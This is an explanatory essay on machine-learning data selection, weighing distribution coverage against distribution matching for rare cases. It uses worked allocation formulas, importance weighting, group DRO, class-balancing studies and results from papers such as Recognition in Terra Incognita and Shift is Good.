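# Must training data cover rare cases? Distribution coverage and distribution matching in machine learning

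## What does it mean for a case to be outside the training data?

In machine learning, a developer gathers examples, called training data, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a program until its outputs fit them. The finished program, called a model, then handles new cases. Models tend to do well on cases like their examples and less well on others. Some researchers conclude that developers should add rare and unfamiliar cases to the training data, even if these end up far more common there than in the world. But people cope with new situations after very few examples, which suggests that a better learner would not need the added cases.

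*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) tested a commercial image-recognition service on photographs of cows in different places. For a cow on an alpine pasture, the top label was "cow", at 99% confidence. For a cow on a beach, the top five labels included water, beach and seashore, but not cow. Three photographs are weak evidence, but the study also measured error rates on pictures from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by passing animals. A classifier trained on pictures from ten sites in the American Southwest misidentified 19% of the animals in other pictures from those sites, and 41% at nine sites it had never seen. The new sites were in the same region and had a similar overall mix of species, so their unfamiliar backgrounds probably caused the extra errors. Cropping each picture to the animal cut the error rates to 8% at the familiar sites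 and 20% at the new ones, so the rate at the new sites was still more than twice as high.

The training distribution, $p(x)$, is the share of the training data made up of each kind of case $x$. The deployment distribution, $q(x)$, is the corresponding share of the cases the model is used on. The support of a distribution is the set of cases with nonzero probability. If the training photographs show cows only on grass, but the model is also used on photographs of cows on beaches, then cows on beaches are outside the support of $p$ but inside the support of $q$. The density ratio $q(x)/p(x)$ measures how much more common a case is in deployment than in training. For cows on beaches, $p(x)$ is zero and the ratio is infinite. Giving some training photographs extra weight can't fix this, because none of them show cows on beaches. Transfer is improvement on one kind of case that comes from training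 on another, such as when training on cows on grass helps a model recognize cows on beaches.

A developer can choose training data in two ways. Distribution matching makes each kind of case as frequent as in deployment, or as in some other chosen target set. Distribution coverage makes sure that every kind of case that matters is well represented, whatever its natural frequency. Suppose the budget is 10,000 photographs of cows. With invented deployment shares, matching prescribes this:

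| Setting | Share in deployment | Photographs | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 90% | 9,000 | 1 |
| Barn | 8% | 800 | 1 |
| Road | 1.9% | 190 | 1 |
| Beach | 0.1% | 10 | 1 |

Coverage might prescribe this:

| Setting | Share in deployment | Photographs | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 90% | 4,000 | 2.25 |
| Barn | 8% | 2,000 | 0.4 |
| Road | 1.9% | 2,000 | 0.095 |
| Beach | 0.1% | 2,000 | 0.005 |

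If every mistake costs the same, what counts is the average error, $\sum_x q(x)e(x)$, where $e(x)$ is the error rate on kind $x$. The beach hardly registers in that sum: going from all wrong to all right there improves the average by a tenth of a percentage point. Now give each mistake a cost $c(x)$, so that the sum becomes $\sum_x q(x)c(x)e(x)$. If a mistake on the beach costs a thousand times as much as one on grass, the beach has a weight of 1 and grass a weight of 0.9. (How far to tilt the mixture is a separate problem.)

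Whether the tilt helps depends on transfer. As a crude approximation, suppose each photograph from another setting is worth $t$ beach photographs to a model learning about cows on beaches. With $t=0$, matching supplies the equivalent of 10 beach photographs and coverage supplies 2,000. With $t=0.1$, the totals are about 1,010 and 2,800. With $t=1$, both are 10,000, and the rare setting needs no special treatment. No real learner has a single $t$ for everything, but much of the dispute about rare cases is about how large $t$ is.

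### The argument for coverage

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. A model is dependable on cases near its training data.
2. Deployment brings cases that the data lack, or barely contain.
3. Mistakes on some of those cases are costly.
4. Developers cannot rely on transfer to those cases from the ones in the data.
5. So developers who need a dependable model must put such cases into the data.

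The opening premise is widely accepted. *distributional shifts*, a page on the forum LessWrong, expresses confidence that ordinary networks will perform well on average as long as deployment resembles training. But a good average can hide poor performance on rare cases. In a 2024 lecture at MIT, Beery described a classifier that had learned raccoons mostly from night-time pictures and did much worse on raccoons in daylight. The training data included some daytime raccoons, so they were inside the support of the training distribution, but there were too few of them.

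On the second premise, Beery says bluntly that no data set has ever represented all of reality, and that the world keeps changing after data collection stops. Many of the missing cases belong to the long tail, the many kinds of case that are each rare but together common. How much harm the mistakes do depends on how the system is used. A person who gets a silly answer from a chatbot can ask again, but when a system acts without anyone checking, no one catches its mistakes before they take effect.

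The evidence on transfer is mixed. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues, 2026) studies models that join a trained vision network to a trained language network and then learn from paired images and text. When the paired data lacked a concept, the joined model failed to recognise it, even though each network had already learned it. Transfer can therefore fail even when a case seems very close to what the model has learned.

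Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) report a more encouraging result in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, where training on some kinds of misleading picture helped a model with other kinds. They collected 124 kinds, such as a picture of a person who carries ski poles but is only walking. OpenAI's o3, a strong model at the time, answered 85% of ordinary questions correctly but only 29% of those about the misleading pictures, where blind guessing would score 41%. They chose the pictures from the mistakes of another model, GPT-4o, so the gap is evidence that such pictures can mislead models but doesn't measure how common they are. They then tuned a small open model on synthetic pictures of some of the kinds. Its accuracy on kinds it had not been trained on rose from 35% to 78%, while its overall performance fell by about 14%. This result supports adding varied cases to training data and is evidence against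 the claim that each kind needs its own examples.

People can learn from a few examples, which challenges the premise about transfer but not the other three. A child who knows cows from a picture book can easily recognize one on a beach. Large transfer is therefore possible for at least some learners, and its unreliability is at most a limitation of current models. The child may have better sample efficiency, meaning that it needs fewer examples to reach a given skill. Or it may have a better prior, meaning what a learner assumes or knows before seeing the examples, since the child has already watched many objects move across many backgrounds before it opens the book.

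Even if we grant all four premises, the conclusion assumes that the model has to answer. A system could instead detect that conditions are unfamiliar and stop. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes an approach in which engineers define an operational design domain, the conditions for which they make their safety claims, and a detector checks for departures from it. Many current detectors use the uncertainty or internal features of an ordinary classifier. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that these detectors cannot do the job, because we should not expect a classifier trained only on familiar classes to identify unfamiliar ones.

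Coverage also has a weakness, because developers can add only the cases they think of. Beery describes a robot vacuum cleaner that kept spreading dog mess through people's homes until its makers collected a large and varied set of pictures of it. One owner replied that he wished they had done the same for rugs, because his robot mistook black stripes on rugs for cliffs.

### Who holds the view

In *Just Ask for Generalization* (October 2021), Eric Jang, then a robotics researcher at Google, argued without qualification that large amounts of diverse data are "more important to generalization than clever model biases". Biases here are assumptions that designers build into a model. He therefore thought that a model generalises in proportion to how fast its builders can feed diverse data into a large enough network. His examples were images by DALL-E, OpenAI's picture generator, of a banana performing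 stand-up comedy and a baby panda looking into a mirror. He believed, but was not sure, that the training data contained no such pictures.

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) provided better evidence in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. CLIP is an OpenAI model that learned from 400 million captioned images. On a newly collected version of ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, most earlier models lost 12 points of accuracy, while CLIP lost 6. Fang and colleagues tested the possible causes separately and traced CLIP's advantage almost entirely to its more varied training images. Learning from captions instead of labels made no difference when the images were the same. The number of images didn't explain the advantage either, since earlier experiments had found that a larger random sample from one distribution raises accuracy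 without raising robustness beyond what that accuracy predicts.

In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), AI podcast host Dwarkesh Patel writes that developers can bring common tasks "into distribution quite easily" through supervised fine-tuning (further training on worked examples) and reinforcement learning (training in which a model acts, a scorer grades the results, and the algorithm makes high-scoring actions more likely). He considers this an expensive substitute for the way people learn, from a millionth as much text. He says each skill requires hundreds of human experts to write examples and marking schemes, and some jobs involve problems every day that are very different from anything in that material.

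Jang and Patel describe much the same practice but hold nearly opposite views about transfer. Jang's approach to a new task is to train a model on many related tasks and then ask for the new one, relying on the variety of the training tasks. Patel thinks each skill has to be trained separately. Only Patel's view supports the premise that transfer is unreliable. If Jang is right, a training set needs breadth but doesn't have to include every rare case.

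### How far outside?

In practice, a case is out of distribution when the training distribution $p(x)$ gives it little or no probability, so being outside the data is a matter of degree. Suppose a network has learned to recognise forks from pictures of steel ones with three or five tines, taken from many angles. A new steel fork of similar design is at worst near the edge of the data. A four-tined fork falls in a gap, because the data include forks with fewer and more tines but none with four. A six-tined fork has ordinary material, shape and lighting but more tines than any fork in the data. A two-pronged wooden fork, seen from below through a glass table against the light, is far from the data in several respects at once, and a person might hesitate over it too. At the extreme, *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) observes that no model can generalise to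 test cases that bear no resemblance to its training data.

The usual geometric definition uses the convex hull of the training data, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains every training point. A new point counts as interpolation if it falls inside the hull and extrapolation if it falls outside. This definition fails badly in high dimensions because new points rarely fall inside the hull. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) cite a theorem for points spread evenly through a $d$-dimensional ball: a new point is likely to fall inside the hull only if there are more than about $2^{d/2}/d$ training points. For $d=100$, that is about 11 trillion. They also tested the 512-dimensional features that a trained network computes from ImageNet pictures. In 30 dimensions chosen at random, only about 1% of test pictures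 fell inside the hull of the training pictures. Networks of this kind classify such pictures well, so being outside the hull cannot be what makes a network fail.

In high dimensions, nearly all of a shape's volume lies near its surface. The outermost hundredth of the radius contains 2% of a flat disc's area, but more than 99.99% of the volume of a thousand-dimensional ball. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) concludes from this that generalising requires extrapolation even when training and test cases come from the same distribution. The gap between three-tined and five-tined forks looks enclosed by training examples, but in a thousand dimensions a step in a random direction from the middle of the gap almost never leads back to them.

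It is even harder to say whether a passage of text is outside the training data, because there is no agreed way to measure the distance between passages. "The invoice is due today" and "The invoice is not due today" differ by one word but mean opposite things. "You must pay the bill by tonight" shares almost no words with the first sentence but means nearly the same thing. Which pair counts as close depends on the model's task.

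One possible measure is the probability that a language model gives to a passage. This is nearly circular, since it uses the model's own output to define what is unfamiliar to the model. It can also give data from a different distribution a higher score than the training data. Suppose the training data follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Up to a constant, the log probability density at $x$ is $-x^2/2$, which averages $-0.5$ over data from that curve. Over data from a much narrower curve, with the same mean and standard deviation 0.1, it averages $-0.005$.

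Researchers have found ways around the problem, but each has limitations. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes a language model trained from scratch on machine-written children's stories that should contain no spelling mistakes, so that any typo is new to the model and the experimenters can control how many it sees. This setup is well controlled but very different from that of a model trained on much of the internet. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *OODBench*, call the boundary "ill-defined" for models that handle both images and text, and most developers do not publish their training data. They therefore selected objects that two scoring models matched poorly to their names, either because the object was incidental to the scene or because it had an odd form. On the hardest of these, most models lost 20 to 30 points of accuracy; GPT-4o, now an old model, fell from 92% to 65%.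 But images that confuse two models may well confuse a third regardless of what its training data contained, so the drop measures difficulty at least as much as absence from the data.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) suggests defining a set of images as out of distribution if the model's accuracy on it falls below a chosen threshold, without reference to the training data. This definition is easy to apply, but it would make the first premise of the coverage argument true by definition and therefore useless as a premise. In *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal (2022) distinguish four meanings of the term and warn that people may mistake progress on one for progress in general.

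For language models, the words of a prompt are only part of the case. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the test distribution as a product of prompts, formats and scoring rules, although these are seldom independent, as a strict product would require. A question on a familiar subject can still be unfamiliar to a model if the tools, the goal or the standard for a good answer has changed. Someone therefore has to decide what counts as a kind of case before any density ratio has a value. For example, the tables above had a row for beaches. Splitting it ever more finely, into beaches at dawn, in fog and in snow, would soon put every photograph outside the data, while merging all the rows into "cows outdoors or in" would leave none outside.

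"Coverage" itself has a second meaning, which belongs to trained models and not to data sets. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define the coverage profile of a model $\hat\pi$ against a reference distribution of answers $\pi$ as

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)=\Pr\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\right],$$

where $x$ is a prompt and $y$ an answer drawn from the reference. This is a density ratio again, now over answers. If the reference gives a good answer probability 0.5 and the model gives it 0.001, the ratio is 500, which counts as a miss at $N=100$ but not at $N=1{,}000$. Low values are good. They matter because a developer can sample many answers and let a verifier, a program or model that judges correctness, pick out a right one. The usual measure of success is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct, and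 Chen and colleagues prove that a good coverage profile is both necessary and sufficient for sampling of this sort to work.

The proofs assume that the training data already cover the task, since a model trained on anything else seems to have little hope of succeeding. If a tenth of the answers in the data are right, and the model's profile against the data at $N/10$ is $\varepsilon$, then picking the best of about $N$ samples fails about $10\varepsilon$ of the time. A base model (a language model trained on a large body of text, before reinforcement learning) can therefore miss a good answer because the data contained nothing like it, or because the data contained it but training left it with too little probability to appear among the samples.

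## Should training data copy the world or cover it?

The easiest way to match deployment is to draw training cases from it at random. For any fixed model, the share of mistakes in such a sample is an unbiased estimate of the average error, $\sum_x q(x)e(x)$, meaning that it is neither too high nor too low on average. With 10,000 cases and a true error rate of 5%, the estimate will usually be within half a percentage point. Training can then search for the model with the lowest estimated error. Because this search favors models that happen to fit the sample, the chosen model's error on its training cases is too low, and an unbiased estimate needs a fresh sample. Random sampling seems the obvious choice if the developer knows the deployment distribution and all mistakes are equally serious.

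A sample that measures the average error well consists mostly of common cases, because they make up most of the average. But that sample may not be the best one for reducing the error, which depends on how much each additional example helps. A model probably learns less from the 9,001st photograph of a cow on grass than from the 11th of a cow on a beach. González and Abu-Mostafa (2015), in *Mismatched Training and Test Distributions Can Outperform Matched Ones*, showed that training on a different distribution from the test distribution can give lower error on new cases than training on the same one, whatever function the model has to learn.

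### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose that cases fall into regions that share nothing, so that examples from one are no help in another. After $n_i$ examples from region $i$, the error rate there is $a\,n_i^{-b}$, where $a$ and $b$ are positive constants. The region makes up a share $q_i$ of deployment, and each mistake in it costs $c_i$. The developer can afford $N$ examples in all and wants to minimise the expected cost per case,

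$$\sum_i q_i\,c_i\,a\,n_i^{-b}.$$

One more example from region $i$ lowers this by about $a\,b\,q_i\,c_i\,n_i^{-(1+b)}$. If that number were larger in one region than in another, moving an example across would help, so at the best allocation it is the same everywhere. Therefore

$$n_i \propto (q_i\,c_i)^{1/(1+b)}.$$

Matching would be $n_i \propto q_i$. The exponent here is less than 1, which shrinks the differences between regions, so at equal cost rare regions get more than their natural share. Take $b=1/2$, a rare region with 1% of deployment, and a single common region with the other 99%. The best share for the rare region is about 4.5% if all mistakes cost the same, and about 50% if mistakes there cost 100 times as much. With $a=1$ and 10,000 examples, the figures are:

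| Examples from the rare region | Error there | Error elsewhere | Average error | Cost per 100 cases if rare mistakes cost 100 and others 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (matched) | 10% | 1.01% | 1.10% | 11.0 |
| 446 (best at equal cost) | 4.7% | 1.02% | 1.06% | 5.7 |
| 5,017 (best at 100 times the cost) | 1.41% | 1.42% | 1.42% | 2.8 |

When all errors matter equally, the gain over matching is real but tiny, about 3% of the average error, and an even split is clearly worse than matching. When some errors matter more than others, the even split cuts the expected loss by 74%, and a developer who used matching would need about 15 times as many examples to do as well. So, at least in this model, most of the case for heavy coverage comes from differences in how much errors matter, not from rarity.

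The formula for equal cost comes from *Shift is Good* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), which illustrates it with a history exam that is 90% European and 10% Chinese. If a student's error on each topic is inversely proportional to the hours spent on it ($b=1$), the best plan is to spend 75% of the time on European history and 25% on Chinese history. This lowers the expected error by 20% compared with a 90/10 split. When learning is slower, the best split is closer to matching. With $b=0.1$, the best share for a 1% region at equal cost is only about 1.5%, because extra examples reduce the error so little.

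In another of Medvedev and colleagues' models, each region is a single fact, which the learner learns fully and permanently from one example. Much of a matched sample therefore repeats common facts. If the $k$-th most common fact has a frequency proportional to $k^{-1.5}$, and there are at least about as many facts as training examples ($N$), the error falls as $N^{-1/3}$ with matching and as $N^{-1/2}$ with the best mixture. Halving the error then takes eight times as much data with matching and four times as much with the best mixture. The best mixture's advantage grows with the size of the training set, whereas in the earlier model it stays a constant factor.

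They also tried the idea on a small language model of about 50 million parameters. Each "skill" was an arbitrary rule for turning one digit into another. Each test problem chained together 10 to 50 skills, some far more common than others. Replacing 30% of the matched problems with single-skill exercises, in which every skill was equally likely, cut the text needed to reach a given error by a factor of 2.2 to 2.6. The exercises were also simpler than the test problems, so I don't credit the whole gain to the change in frequencies.

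Medvedev and colleagues also prove that, with three or more unrelated regions, a deployment distribution picked at random has zero probability of being one for which matching is exactly optimal, unless the error doesn't depend on the amount of data. But the gain from departing from matching can be small. The theorem gives no minimum, and in the table above the gain at equal cost was 3%.

Training on data that doesn't match the deployment distribution can help even a good learner. Pérez-Guijarro (2025) proves this in *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing*, assuming that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse). The proof constructs a task in which a secret key of $n$ bits determines the label of every $n$-bit input. Deployment inputs are random, and without the key, no learner that runs in a reasonable time can distinguish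 their labels from coin flips. But the labels of $n$ special inputs together give the key. With $n=100$, these are 100 inputs among about $10^{30}$, so a sample that matches deployment will practically never contain one. Training only on the special inputs reveals the key, which determines every other label.

The example is artificial, and Pérez-Guijarro leaves open whether natural examples exist. It is also the opposite of the history exam, because a few odd cases are worth studying precisely when everything else follows from them.

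A mismatch between the training and target distributions can help or hurt. *When do data mixtures improve scaling laws?* (2026) analyses a regression problem in which $n$ samples from a shifted distribution can be more informative about the target than $n$ samples from the target itself, if the shift puts more weight on fine detail. If the shift puts less weight on fine detail, the samples are much less useful. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression* (2021) kept the training distribution fixed and varied the test distribution over handwritten 8s and 9s. Some mismatched test distributions gave lower error than the matched one, and others gave higher.

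### What transfer does to the formula

The allocation results above assume that examples from one region don't reduce the error in another. Medvedev and colleagues also consider a common model of transfer, in which each region's error is the sum of a part that falls with the total number of examples and a part that falls with the number from that region. The mixture affects only the second part, so the best shares stay the same, but the gain from using them is a smaller fraction of the total error. They add that more complicated patterns of transfer could make the gain larger.

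The best shares change if examples from one region also help in the other. Suppose each example from one of the table's two regions is worth $t=0.1$ examples from the other. If all mistakes count equally, the best number of rare examples is then zero, since 10,000 common examples are already worth 1,000 rare ones. If rare mistakes count 100 times as much, an even split is still about right, but it lowers the total weighted error by only 33% compared with matching, down from 74%.

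A developer seldom knows $t$ in advance. Collecting rare examples that turn out to be unnecessary wastes part of the budget, but leaving them out when there is no transfer produces a model that has learned nothing about the rare region. The second mistake is worse, which is a decent argument for including at least some rare cases even where transfer seems likely.

### Preparing for an unknown deployment

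The formula also needs the deployment frequencies. A developer who doesn't know them might want a guarantee for every possible case. The worst-case risk of a model $f$ is its largest loss on any input in the domain $\mathcal X$,

$$r_{\mathrm{wc}}(f)=\max_{x\in\mathcal X}\ell\big(f(x),f^*(x)\big),$$

where $f^*(x)$ is the right answer and the loss $\ell$ is, say, 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Loukas, Martinkus and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizing to any diverse distribution*, note that learning from examples generally cannot minimise this unless the examples include every possible input. They propose something weaker, the distributionally diverse risk:

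$$r_{\mathrm{dd}}(f;\gamma)=\max_{q:\,H(q)\ge H(u)-\gamma}\ \mathbb E_{x\sim q}\big[\ell(f(x),f^*(x))\big].$$

This is the model's average error under the worst deployment distribution $q$ whose entropy $H$ falls short of the maximum by at most $\gamma$. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and the uniform distribution $u$ has the most. A distribution spread evenly over half the domain has a shortfall of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, and one spread evenly over a hundredth of the domain has a shortfall of $\ln 100$, or about 4.6.

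A model with 1% error over the whole domain can be wrong about everything in a subset that makes up 1% of the domain. If deployment falls entirely within that subset, the model's error rate is 100%. Allowing only a smaller shortfall prevents this, but at $\gamma=0.69$ a deployment distribution could still put about 28% of its cases in the bad subset.

Loukas and colleagues prove that uniform training is optimal by this measure. Suppose training can reach the same average error $\varepsilon$, below one half, on any training distribution, and the mistakes could be anywhere. Then the worst model that uniform training could produce has a distributionally diverse risk no higher than the worst model from any other training distribution. The proof depends on the fraction of the domain the model gets wrong, because the larger that fraction is, the higher the model's error can be on a spread-out deployment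 distribution. With uniform training, the fraction is exactly $\varepsilon$. With uneven training it can be larger, because mistakes can fall where examples are scarce. For example, if half the domain supplies only 1% of the training cases, a model with 1% error on the training distribution could be wrong about that entire half.

Loukas and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem ignores the learner's built-in biases, including those from the choice of model and of how to represent the data. It also ignores sampling error, the gap between a model's error on a finite training set and its error on the distribution the set was drawn from. They also note that the theorem matters less when the developer knows something about deployment.

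The theorem makes large omissions by ignoring built-in biases and sampling error. Without built-in biases, it leaves out transfer, so it allows for a model that has learned cows everywhere else but is wrong about every cow on a beach. Without sampling error, it misses that broader coverage can raise a model's average error on its own training distribution. In the two-region table, that error was 1.10% with matching and 1.41% with an even split, each with 10,000 training examples, so the assumption of an equal $\varepsilon$ fails even there. "Uniform" also depends on the choice of domain. Pictures drawn uniformly from all possible arrangements of pixels would nearly all be static, so the domain has to be something like the set of natural objects. The theorem supports coverage for a developer who knows almost nothing about deployment or transfer, and few developers are in that position.

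### Training for the worst-off group

A developer who can sort cases into groups can protect against poor performance on rare ones more directly. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, trains a model to minimise the average loss of whichever group currently has the highest. In the two-region example, choosing data with the same aim would mean taking equal numbers from each region, which is almost exactly the best allocation when mistakes in the rare region count 100 times as much. Focusing only on the worst-off group in effect gives mistakes on rare groups a very high weight.

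Group DRO has a mixed record in the results that Loukas and colleagues compile. On CivilComments, a test of classifying online comments, it raised accuracy on the worst-off group from 56.0% to 69.1%, while average accuracy fell from 92.2% to 90.2%. Sampling the two classes equally often did just as well on the worst-off group, at 69.2%. Group DRO did worse than ordinary training on satellite images from later years than the training data, where accuracy in the worst region fell from 32.3% to 30.8%. It also did worse on PovertyMap, where the test countries are absent from the training data. The correlation between predictions and true values in the worst-off group fell from 0.45 to 0.39. A likely reason is that the group that does worst in training may not be the one that does worst in a later year or another country.

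### Reweighting instead of collecting

Rare examples can be expensive, whereas weights cost nothing. Importance weighting multiplies each training example's loss by the density ratio $q(x)/p(x)$, and on average this turns a sample from one distribution into an estimate for another:

$$\mathbb E_{x\sim p}\left[\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\ell(x)\right]=\sum_x p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\ell(x)=\sum_x q(x)\,\ell(x).$$

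(Reinforcement learning uses similar ratios between policies.) In principle, then, a developer could train on whatever data is available and weight it to match deployment or resemble a uniform distribution.

The identity fails when $p(x)$ is zero somewhere that $q(x)$ is not, as with the missing cows on beaches. When $p(x)$ is small there but not zero, the identity holds but the estimate becomes very noisy. Suppose a region supplies 1% of 10,000 training examples but half of the cases in deployment. Each of its 100 examples gets a weight of 50, and each of the others about 0.5. By a standard rule of thumb, the weighted estimate is about as precise as one from 400 equally weighted examples. One wrong label among the 100 also affects the estimate as much as 99 wrong labels elsewhere.

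Loukas and colleagues weighted training sets towards uniformity, using a separate model to estimate $p(x)$. They capped the largest weights because, in their theory, large weights can worsen ordinary generalisation. On animal pictures from cameras absent from the training data, a score that counts every species equally rose from 31.0 to 35.5 with the best variant, but only to 31.5 with the basic one. On several other data sets, the estimate of $p(x)$ was poor and the weighting made little difference.

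In large neural networks, the effect of weighting some examples more heavily can fade during training. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, weighting the examples to favour one class by up to 256 to 1. The weighting changed the predictions a good deal early in training, but its effect had mostly gone after enough passes through the data. By then, networks trained with very different weightings agreed on 82% of test images, on average, while networks that differed only in their random starting points agreed on 78%.

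A straight line fitted to a curve has to be wrong somewhere, and the weights on the training examples determine where. A large network can fit every example, so it doesn't face this trade-off. Earlier theory, for linear models on data that a straight boundary can separate, had shown that continued training moves the boundary towards the one with the widest margin between the classes. The position of that boundary depends on where the examples lie, not on their weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later gave a fuller theoretical account, and *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports a small replication with the same result.

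The finding has limits. Byrd and Lipton restored some of the weights' effect with L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, and with batch normalisation, which rescales signals inside the network. For a language model learning to recognise paraphrases, the effect of the more extreme weights also took over 100 passes through the data to settle, and developers typically stop such training after three or four. Weights may therefore work well enough in practice, but how well depends on when training stops.

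Removing examples of one class, unlike down-weighting them, changed the networks' predictions. This fits the explanation, because removal changes which examples are in the training set. These results also suggest that showing a network the same ten beach photographs 200 times is a poor substitute for showing it 2,000 different ones. For large networks, at least, coverage has to come mainly from new cases.

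### Natural and balanced classes

Weiss and Provost (2003) ran the most thorough older test of matching in *Learning When Training Data are Costly*. They used decision trees, which sort cases through a series of questions into final groups called leaves. For each of 26 two-class data sets, they kept the training set the same size and varied the share of the rarer class from 2% to 95%. The test sets kept the natural proportions.

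The natural class proportions generally did well on error rate, though they were clearly not the best choice on 9 of the 26 data sets. An even split between classes was not among the best options on any of the 12 most imbalanced data sets. One task was to recognise the letter "a" among other letters, where "a" made up 3.9% of the natural data. Training on that share gave 2.8% error, compared with 5.4% for an even split and 2.6% for a 10% share, which did best.

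On some data sets, the best training mixture had a smaller share of the rare class than the original data, not a larger one as the allocation formula would predict. This is less puzzling given that the two classes share a boundary and are not separate regions. The result also shows a weakness of error rate as a measure. In a data set about abalone, 8.7% of cases belonged to the rare class, and training with a 2% share gave the lowest error, 9.0%. A rule that never predicted the rare class would have had an error of 8.7%. Trees can evidently achieve a low error rate while almost ignoring the cases that someone may care about most.

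Weiss and Provost therefore also used the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a model scores a random member of the rare class higher than a random member of the common one. This measure doesn't depend on how common each class is. By this measure, an even split was among the best options on 19 of the 26 data sets, and the natural proportions were clearly not the best on 12. The choice of mixture also seemed to matter less as training sets grew. Whether matching or coverage worked better for the same trees and data thus depended on whether common cases dominated the score.

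Resampling has a side effect, the loss of calibration. A model is calibrated if events to which it gives a probability of 75% happen 75% of the time. Suppose the natural ratio of rare to common cases is 1 to 5 and the developer trains on equal numbers. A leaf with 30 rare and 10 common training cases then implies a 75% chance of the rare class. But the training set has five times as many rare cases per common one as the world does, so each common case should count five times:

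$$\frac{30}{30+5\times 10}=37.5\%.$$

In general, the correction divides the odds of the rare class by the oversampling ratio. Weiss and Provost found that, with balanced training sets, it lowered the error rate by a relative 10.6% and made results worse on only one of the 26 data sets. The correction requires a good estimate of the natural class ratio, which developers do not always have.

Some practitioners deliberately leave the predicted probabilities of rare cases too high, because missing a rare case is worse than a false alarm. It is cleaner to correct the probabilities and lower the threshold for raising an alarm. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold should be about 1%.

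Oversampling the wrong examples can teach a model a false association. If the developer adds 2,000 photographs of cows on beaches but none of empty beaches, the model learns that a beach is a good sign of a cow. Adding beach photographs with and without cows, in their natural ratio, avoids this and still gives the model practice on beaches.

Balancing can also do harm when future data turn out to be less balanced than the training data. *Selective Mixup Helps with Distribution Shifts, But Not (Only) because of Mixup* (2023) studied methods that in effect resample training data towards equal classes. On a collection of yearbook pictures, these methods helped when the training data came from earlier years and the test data from later, more balanced ones. They did harm when the experimenters swapped the two periods.

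### Training in an easier setting

In reinforcement learning, a developer chooses the setting in which a model practises. *The Indoor-Training Effect* (Bono, Madan and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of training agents (programs that choose actions) on 60 variants of the video games PacMan, Pong and Breakout. Some agents trained and were tested in the same noisy version of a game, where random disturbances sometimes led to positions that ordinary moves could not produce. Others trained in the version without noise and were tested in the noisy one.

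In several cases the agents trained in the quiet version did better. In one PacMan maze, they scored higher on average over 500 agents at both levels of noise, with two learning algorithms and two ways of exploring. The effect also appeared when the experimenters changed how the ghosts or the opponent's paddle moved instead of adding noise. Bono and colleagues compare it to learning tennis indoors, where a player can master the basic strokes without the wind. These were simple agents in small games, so the result shows that the effect can happen more than it shows how to train large models.

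The effect depended on what the agents explored. When both kinds of agent explored much the same situations and actions, the agent trained in the quiet version did as well or better. When it missed situations or actions that the other had explored, the agent with matched training did better.

This is evidence against matching, but it gives little support for adding many rare cases, since the better training setting was often the less varied one. That setting had to include the situations that mattered, but it could leave out the disturbances that made them harder to learn from. In a video about the work, Madan and Bono (2025) say they do not yet have a way to design such settings deliberately.

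## Do models fail where their data are thin?

The formulas for dividing a training budget assume that a model's error on one kind of case falls as it trains on more examples of that kind. If that is true, and if training on one kind helps little with others, models should do worst on the kinds that are rarest in their data.

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gave a theoretical reason to expect models to fail where their data are thin. Large networks usually fit nearly all their training labels, even those of unusual or mislabelled examples, which learners should ignore according to older theory. Feldman argued that a learner has to memorise such examples if its data have a long tail. He treats each class as a mixture of subtypes, such as photographs of birds that differ in species, angle and background. In the simplest version of his model, a learner can't work out the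 label of one subtype from the others, but it can learn the label from a single example.

Suppose a learner has 1,000 photographs drawn at random from deployment. Common subtypes make up 89% of cases, 100 unusual subtypes make up 0.1% each, and 10,000 freakish subtypes make up 0.0001% each. On average, about 37 of the unusual subtypes appear exactly once in the sample, and so do about 10 of the freakish ones. Memorising the 37 unusual labels lets the learner handle another 3.7% of deployment, while memorising the 10 freakish ones adds only 0.001%. But a single photograph doesn't show how common its subtype is, so the learner has to memorise all 47. The average price of ignoring one of them is the expected frequency of a subtype that has appeared exactly once in $n$ examples:

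$$\tau_1=\frac{\mathbb E\left[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}{\mathbb E\left[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]},$$

where $\alpha$ is the frequency of a subtype and the averages run over all subtypes. Here it is about 0.0008, or $0.8/n$.

Feldman's example has 50,000 training examples and 50,000 subtypes, whose frequencies are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. About 17% of the training examples are the only ones of their subtype. With ten equally common classes, the lowest possible error is about 15%, and a learner that doesn't fit those examples has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

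Another 37 or so of the unusual subtypes don't appear in the sample of 1,000 photographs, and memorising can't help with those. A developer who collected one photograph of each unusual subtype would use a tenth of the 1,000 photographs and remove the 3.7% of error that the missing subtypes cause. Feldman's model supports coverage, but only because it assumes that nothing transfers between subtypes.

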